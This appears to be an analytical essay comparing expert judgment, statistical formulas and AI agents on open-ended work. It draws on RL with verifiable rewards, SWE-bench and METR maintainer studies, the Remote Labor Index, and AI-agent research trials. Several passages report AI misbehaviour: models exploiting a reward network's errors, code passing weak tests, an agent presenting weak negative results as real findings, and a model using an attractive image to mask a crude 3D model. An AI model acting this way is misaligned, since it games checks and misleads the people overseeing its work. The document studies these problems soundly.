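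The 1.96 limits to 5 percent the risk of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If the better method is right 75 percent of the time, the required numbers are:

| Accuracy of the other method, percent | Cases needed for each method |
|---|---|
| 73 | 7,500 |
| 70 | 1,250 |
| 65 | 325 |
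| 55 | 85 |

The numbers rise so steeply because halving the gap roughly quadruples the cases needed to detect it. Dawes estimated that fitting a formula takes 15 or 20 past cases per cue, so 100 outcomes are enough for a formula with five cues. But if a clinic then tested the formula and its expert on 100 new patients each, the typical chance error in the difference would be about 6 points, so the test could not reliably detect that the formula was 5 points better.

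Comparing a formula with an expert takes fewer cases when both predict the same ones, because only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If the formula alone is right in 10 percent of cases and the expert alone in 5 percent, about 470 cases are enough to detect the 5-point gap. The reduction depends on how often the two make the same mistakes, and disappears if their errors are unrelated.

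The parole officer who makes 250 forecasts a year would need almost two years to make 470, and the last outcomes would be known two years later. With separate samples, collecting 1,250 forecasts would take five years, and the last outcomes would be known after seven. By then the officer may have retired, or the relations between cues and outcomes may have changed.

### AI systems that practise on checkable answers

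Large language models first learn to predict text. Developers can then train them further with reinforcement learning, which scores their attempts at problems and makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. The reward is called verifiable if a program can compute it, for instance by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running code through a set of tests.

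The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward *r*. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (*r* − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones and less likely to produce answers like the wrong ones. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems therefore have to be difficult but not impossible for the model, as practice problems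 do for people.

One version of DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition during this training. The model gets many attempts and quick, clear results, and failure has no serious consequences. The same is true for someone playing a video game, which Larrick and Feiler use as an example of a "kind" learning environment.

An AI system of this kind needs fast feedback because training takes many rounds, and each round uses answers from the latest version of the model. If outcomes took two years to arrive, each round would take two years. Forgetting, which makes slow feedback a problem for a parole officer, isn't an issue here because developers can store every attempt until its outcome arrives. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the answers took too long to evaluate, and that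 its model had improved less in that area. Faster tests and more computing power could reduce this practical obstacle.

The check can also be fast but wrong. A program might pass every test because it handles only the examples in the tests, and training would then reward a bad solution. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score answers in its reasoning training because the model being trained may learn to exploit that network's mistakes, which would raise the scores without improving the answers.

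Researchers disagree about how much models learn from this training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the untrained models solved more when given a large number of attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made models more consistent at finding solutions they could already reach, much as a model of a judge applies the judge's own policy more consistently. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for longer and found that the trained model could solve some problems that the original could not solve in any number of attempts.

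These gains may not carry over to other work. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of those that had become good at maths did not show similar gains in other fields. The researchers also trained copies of one model on the same kind of maths problems. Copies trained by reinforcement learning improved in other fields too, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse in them. The training method may therefore explain why many models' gains did not carry over.

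The other fields in that study included science questions, coding, planning and following instructions, and the researchers could score all of them. The study is good evidence that practice on one checkable task can help with another. In Hogarth's terms, the match between learning and application was still fairly close, and it could be much looser for a task such as giving advice.

Some developers try to train models for such work by writing a checklist for each question and having another AI model mark the answers against it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model this way to answer medical questions. It scored up to about 30 percent higher on HealthBench, a test of health advice, than models rewarded with a single overall rating. But HealthBench also marks answers against checklists, written by doctors, so the study shows only that this training improves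 checklist scores. Finding out whether the advice was better for patients would require records of what happened to them.

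## How open-ended work delegated to AI compares with these conditions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent a research question, six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and additional credit for experiments. An agent is an AI system that works through many steps by itself, such as writing programs, running them and searching the web. The agent had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. It had no list of papers to choose from, and no program could check whether the finished paper was good.

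A lender that predicts defaults is at the other extreme, with two possible answers and a record of which was right. Most of the work that people give to AI systems falls somewhere between the two:

| Task | Stable relations | Many similar cases | Fixed criterion | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan default | Mostly, until the economy or the borrowers change | Thousands of past loans | Yes: repaid or not | Clear but slow, and only for loans granted |
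| Fixing software that has a full set of tests | Mostly, within one program | Many past fixes, though each fault is partly new | Largely: the fix passes the tests or fails them | Minutes for the tests, much longer for anything they miss |
| Running a research project | Partly, since new findings change what is worth studying | Few projects on the same question | Partly: reviewers judge quality and often disagree | Months for reviews, years for influence |
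| Setting an organisation's strategy | Weak, since rivals respond | Very few | Disputed | Years, and nobody sees how another strategy would have done |

These entries are rough, and a task can be stronger on one condition and weaker on another. A programmer learns whether a fix passed its tests much sooner than a lender learns whether a loan was repaid, but passing tests is a less complete criterion than repayment. A task can also meet the conditions and still be hard. Kahneman and Klein class loan default as a low-validity task because so few borrowers default.

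A task can also have a fixed criterion even if it has countless possible outputs. Nobody could list every way to repair a faulty program, but tests can sort any repair into pass or fail. Meehl's result does not extend to such work, because it concerns choices from a short list. Researchers can still find out who does the work better if the tests measure what people want from it.

### Code that passes its tests

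In software, researchers can see how much a nearly complete criterion can leave out, because they can score the same fix by running tests and by asking the people responsible for the program. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two kinds of score in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the problems. Nearly all of these fixes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each one.

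The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and rejected about a third of them. METR therefore divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 68 percent, the acceptance rate for the human fixes. For example, if 60 percent of a model's fixes pass the tests and the maintainers would accept 24 percent, the adjusted acceptance rate is 24/68, or 35 percent. This reduces the gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate from 36 percentage points to 25.

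In the real data, the average gap was 35 points before adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency and 24 points after. Even with that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. Some of the rejected fixes had only stylistic faults, but others broke a different part of the program or did not solve the problem.

The adjustment adds some uncertainty. Because it is based on only 47 human fixes, the true acceptance rate for such fixes could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent, and METR's margins of error don't account for this. In the example, the gap would then be between 16 and 30 points. The test score is too high throughout that range, but the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

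METR does not conclude that AI agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a fix after hearing from the maintainers. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a smaller study in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Of its attempts, 38 percent passed the human developers' tests, but when METR's staff examined 15 of its fixes by hand, none could be used without further work. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation. Staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four, while the original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per task. Even the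 unfinished work could therefore have saved time, though these estimates are subjective and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR points out that developers train models on automatic scores, so models may improve faster on what tests can measure than on things like documentation. If so, the gap between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate could grow even as both rise. The 2026 study found weak signs of this, with the acceptance rate rising about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score. But the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

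Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers switch to a harder set of problems, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

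Some of the broken tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions, so a correct fix could fail. In others, the tests checked too little to catch an incomplete fix. The best models' scores had risen in eight months from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent, or 587 of the 731 tasks. If about 219 tasks are broken, only 512 are sound, so at least 75 of the 587 passes must have been on broken tasks. The score doesn't show whether the models solved these properly, guessed the missing details or passed because the tests were weak.

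The true number of broken tasks could be higher, since the detailed reviews covered only tasks the filter had flagged. The engineers found low-coverage tests in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the AI-assisted review.

These tests meet the reliability part of Kahneman and Klein's requirement for "a reliable and measurable criterion" very well, because a fix gets the same result each time someone runs them, although that result can be wrong. The maintainers were less reliable, since they turned down human fixes that their own projects had accepted, but they considered project needs that the tests leave out. A comparison of AI systems and people would be more convincing if it used both the tests and maintainers' judgments.

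### Code written and software released

A fix that maintainers accept is still only a step towards software that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. For developers who had adopted all three, output multiplied as follows:

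| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

With AI, these developers' output nearly tripled when measured in commits but rose by 30 percent when measured in releases. The study also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

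Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. People still have to review code and prepare releases, and more code does little good if nobody has time for the later stages. The paper measures this with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how easily one input can replace another. Its estimate is 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version of the model with one stage and equal weights,

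output = (½ · *A*⁻³ + ½ · *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the code coming from the earlier stage, *H* is the human work at the later stage, and both start at 1. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 is −3. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent, unless people also did more work at the later stage or AI took over some of it.

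The small rise in releases is not evidence that the AI systems wrote bad code. The researchers had no direct measure of quality, and their data leave out software that companies write for their own use. They also did not assign tools to developers at random, although tests with non-AI tools support their method. The lack of growth in app use could mean that the new apps are poor or that people take a while to discover them, and the researchers could not determine which.

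### A research project and 240 freelance jobs

Research has no automatic test of success, so Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had an agent work on each without seeing the paper. Neither study was public yet, so the agent could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

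Both sets of authors rejected the result. The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, and the reviewers were confident in these scores. The agent, which used Opus 4.8, had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions much like those the human researchers chose. But it tested its ideas on small datasets that it had put together by hand or generated artificially, and then presented the weak negative results as real findings.

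Fast feedback did not prevent these failures. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They finished with time left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and found nearly all the same failures.

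The evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. More anonymous reviewing would have had other problems, such as inconsistent decisions. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. The scores of 1 and 2 are low enough that more lenient reviewers would probably have reached the same decision, but a borderline paper would have been much harder to judge.

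The study also has no human comparison group. The original researchers worked on their questions for months, and no second team attempted them with the agents' six days and budget. The results show that the agents fell short of the conference's standard, but not how well people would have done under the same limits.

The Remote Labor Index does compare AI systems with people, on a much wider range of work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and web apps. A professional has already been paid to complete each one, and human evaluators decide whether the AI system's version is at least as good.

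When the index came out, the best agent managed this on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for the model Fable 5, or about 38 projects. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. The increase took less than a year. Part of it may come from better agent software, including a second agent that criticises the work before it goes to the evaluators.

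The models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project went up, so length alone is a poor guide to which jobs to delegate. Models can fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

The professional's version was better than even the best model's on about 84 percent of the projects. On this measure of quality, that is direct evidence in favour of people for this kind of work, but the measure leaves out cost. The average project was worth $600, while the agents had a spending limit of $50 each, or $150 for Fable 5. A client might sensibly choose a slightly worse drawing at a quarter of the price, as Grove and Meehl would count a tie in accuracy as a win for the cheaper method.

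The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human decisions about earlier models, whose success rate was about 3 percent, then applied it to two newer ones. The judge estimated success rates of 17.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 18.8 percent for Opus 4.8, which were 2.9 and 2.3 times the rates from human evaluators. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software, which AI systems are still bad at.

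### Where AI has succeeded at long or novel work

AI systems have also done well at tasks that were new and far from simple. Kirgis and colleagues list several in their survey of earlier work:

| System or project | Result | How the developers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Improvements on mathematical and computing problems | A program scored every candidate automatically |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Agents trained a small language model faster than the human baseline | Training speed and the model's quality |
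| Automated weak-to-strong researcher | Agents improved a method of training strong models with weaker ones, beating a limited human comparison | The trained model's performance |
| AI Scientist-v2 | One of three papers scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop | Anonymous peer review |
| Zochi | A paper accepted at a leading conference on language research | Peer review, with people helping on the manuscript and replies to reviewers |

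In the first three rows, an automatic score told the system whether each attempt was an improvement. This makes it possible to search. If an attempt has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of working, 100 attempts have an 87 percent chance of including at least one that works, and a perfect automatic check will find it. Without such a check, somebody has to read all 100.

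The check has to be very accurate when good answers are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 attempts are good, and the check passes all of them along with 5 percent of the bad ones. It will then pass 49 bad attempts, and only 29 percent of the attempts that pass will be good. A system that searches harder will find more good attempts, but also more bad ones that pass the check.

The same condition can hold for a project that takes months. An agent translating a large program into another programming language can run the original program's tests on the new version after every change. A mathematician may spend years looking for a proof, but a computer can quickly check one written in a formal language. Success at either task would be real evidence of skill at long or original work, but weaker evidence of skill at a task like setting strategy, where nobody can check whether each step was a good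 one.

Delegated work can succeed without a checkable criterion, though. The 38 freelance projects had no automatic score, and people judged the finished work. The two accepted papers are also some evidence of success, but peer review is a weak check on a system that can easily produce many papers. If a poor paper has a 10 percent chance of being accepted, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues note that developers can announce the acceptances without mentioning the rest. AI Scientist-v2's record is more informative than most because its developers reported submitting three papers.

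### What a missing condition implies

The comparisons behind Meehl's result depended on conditions that strategy lacks, so the result does not show that an AI system would set an organisation's strategy better than its directors. Formulas also outperformed experts partly because they were consistent. AI agents may lack that consistency, since an agent can produce two quite different plans from the same request.

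The lack of conditions that favor a formula doesn't mean people must be better at open-ended work. People need some of those same conditions to become skilled, and observers need some of them to find out who is better.

If relations between causes and results are unstable, a model trained on old cases and a director with 30 years' experience may both give outdated advice, unless the director notices the change or understands its cause. AI's own performance also changes quickly. Burgess's score stayed the same until somebody revised it, whereas the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year. A careful comparison may therefore be out of date by the time it appears, even if the work hasn't changed. Kirgis and colleagues already plan to repeat their study with newer models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5.

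A shortage of similar cases affects people at least as much as AI systems. Few executives, for example, have had much practice at buying companies. A language model may have read about thousands of acquisitions, but those accounts could mislead it because companies publicise their successes more than their failures. It isn't clear which would be more accurate. Evaluators can compensate for the shortage by scoring many different cases together, as forecasting tournaments do and as the Remote Labor Index does with its 240 projects. They can't do this for one organisation's strategy, because the organisation may make such a decision only once in ten years.

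A fixed criterion is the hardest missing condition to work around. Developers can't easily train a model to produce good strategies if nobody can say what a good one is. People can learn without a single score, as fire captains do by watching how fires respond, but a company director gets less direct feedback, because profits may rise due to the strategy or because a rival failed. Observers comparing strategies have the same problem, and two who want different things from the organisation may disagree about which strategy was better even when they have all the facts.

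When feedback is slow or missing, people can gain confidence without gaining skill. Kahneman and Klein warn that some people succeed by luck in unpredictable environments and then develop an illusion of skill. A director whose one bold decision succeeded may develop this illusion, and an AI system trained on published accounts of such directors might learn the same mistaken lesson. An observer would need the outcomes of hundreds of decisions to detect a modest difference in skill between the director and the AI system, and would have to wait years for each outcome.

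Where these conditions are missing, the old comparisons of statistical prediction with expert judgment don't show whether people are better than AI systems, worse or equally good. Showing that people are better requires comparing their work with the AI system's, as the Remote Labor Index does. It found that professionals did better on most projects, and this would be equally strong evidence if all four conditions had held. But it covers freelance jobs that evaluators could look at and judge within a reasonable time, so it doesn't show who would be better at strategy.

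### Judging and supervising the work

When no automatic score is good enough, someone has to judge the work. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that only experts can set the standard for AI systems in fields such as health care, defence and finance. They say ordinary raters lack the knowledge, AI judges may agree with each other and still be wrong, and AI companies can't credibly grade their own products. Several of them work for Forum AI, which builds the kind of evaluations they recommend, so they also have an interest in the answer.

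They interview experts about particular AI answers, turn the experts' reasoning into written standards and have an AI judge apply them. In a test on news questions, two experts who used the standards to rate neutrality had an agreement score of .72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the experts' joint decisions well. An AI model without the standards did much worse at judging the quality of an answer's sources.

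Goldfarb and colleagues, drawing partly on Kahneman and Klein, say that health care diagnosis, intelligence analysis and legal reasoning arguably include important tasks that meet the conditions for skilled intuition. This is too generous, because Shanteau, whom they also cite, put intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. An evaluator would have to show that experts are skilled at the particular judgment it needs, and a long career in the field is not enough to show this.

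They also take from Meehl's tradition the lesson that expertise is most reliable when people turn it into explicit procedures. Dawes would have agreed with much of this. But the formulas in that tradition beat experts at predicting outcomes, while Forum AI's judge counts as successful when it agrees with experts. In this respect it resembles a statistical model fitted to an expert's judgments, and it can copy the experts' mistakes too. For a quality such as neutrality there may be no outcome to check, so agreement among informed people could be the best criterion available. With medical advice, researchers can find out what happened to the patients.

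The need for expert judges also doesn't prove that experts would do the work better themselves. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which people look for a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky", but everyone recognises it as right. A client may likewise recognise a good animation without being able to make one. In other cases judging takes nearly as much skill as doing the work, as with the 3D model that a judge had to open in design software.

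Kahneman and Klein's advice to keep algorithms under human supervision is easier to follow when results can be checked against a forecast, as when a lender compares its monthly default rate with the predicted rate. A supervisor has no such number for software or a research paper written by an AI agent. The supervisor has to examine the work, and there may be 17 times as much code to read as before.

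Better AI could also worsen automation bias, the passivity of people who supervise an algorithm, so a more accurate agent doesn't guarantee fewer errors in the finished product. As an invented example, suppose that half of an agent's fixes are faulty and its reviewer, expecting trouble, catches 90 percent of the faulty ones, so five faulty fixes in every 100 get through. A better agent makes only 10 faulty fixes in 100, but its reviewer has come to trust it and catches 40 percent of them, so six get through.

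Recht adds that practitioners who spend too much time deferring to automated rules can lose their expertise. A reviewer who no longer writes software gets less of the practice and feedback that made their reviews useful. The organisation may not notice for a long time, because a reviewer who approves everything leaves much the same record as one who checks carefully and finds nothing wrong.

A team could measure how well a reviewer catches an AI agent's mistakes by occasionally putting a fix with a known fault in the review queue and recording how often the reviewer catches it. This gives the reviewer's work a fixed criterion and fast feedback, even if the agent's work has neither. However, the test measures only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, and it would not work for strategy, where nobody knows in advance which plans are mistakes.

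For such decisions, Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, a method Klein devised. Members of a project team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. People think of more criticisms when they treat failure as certain, and the exercise makes it easier to voice doubts that the team has begun to suppress. A board could use the method on an AI system's plan just as it would on one of its own plans. The premortem requires no record of similar cases and no agreed score, but a longer list of criticisms does not guarantee that the board will choose a better plan.
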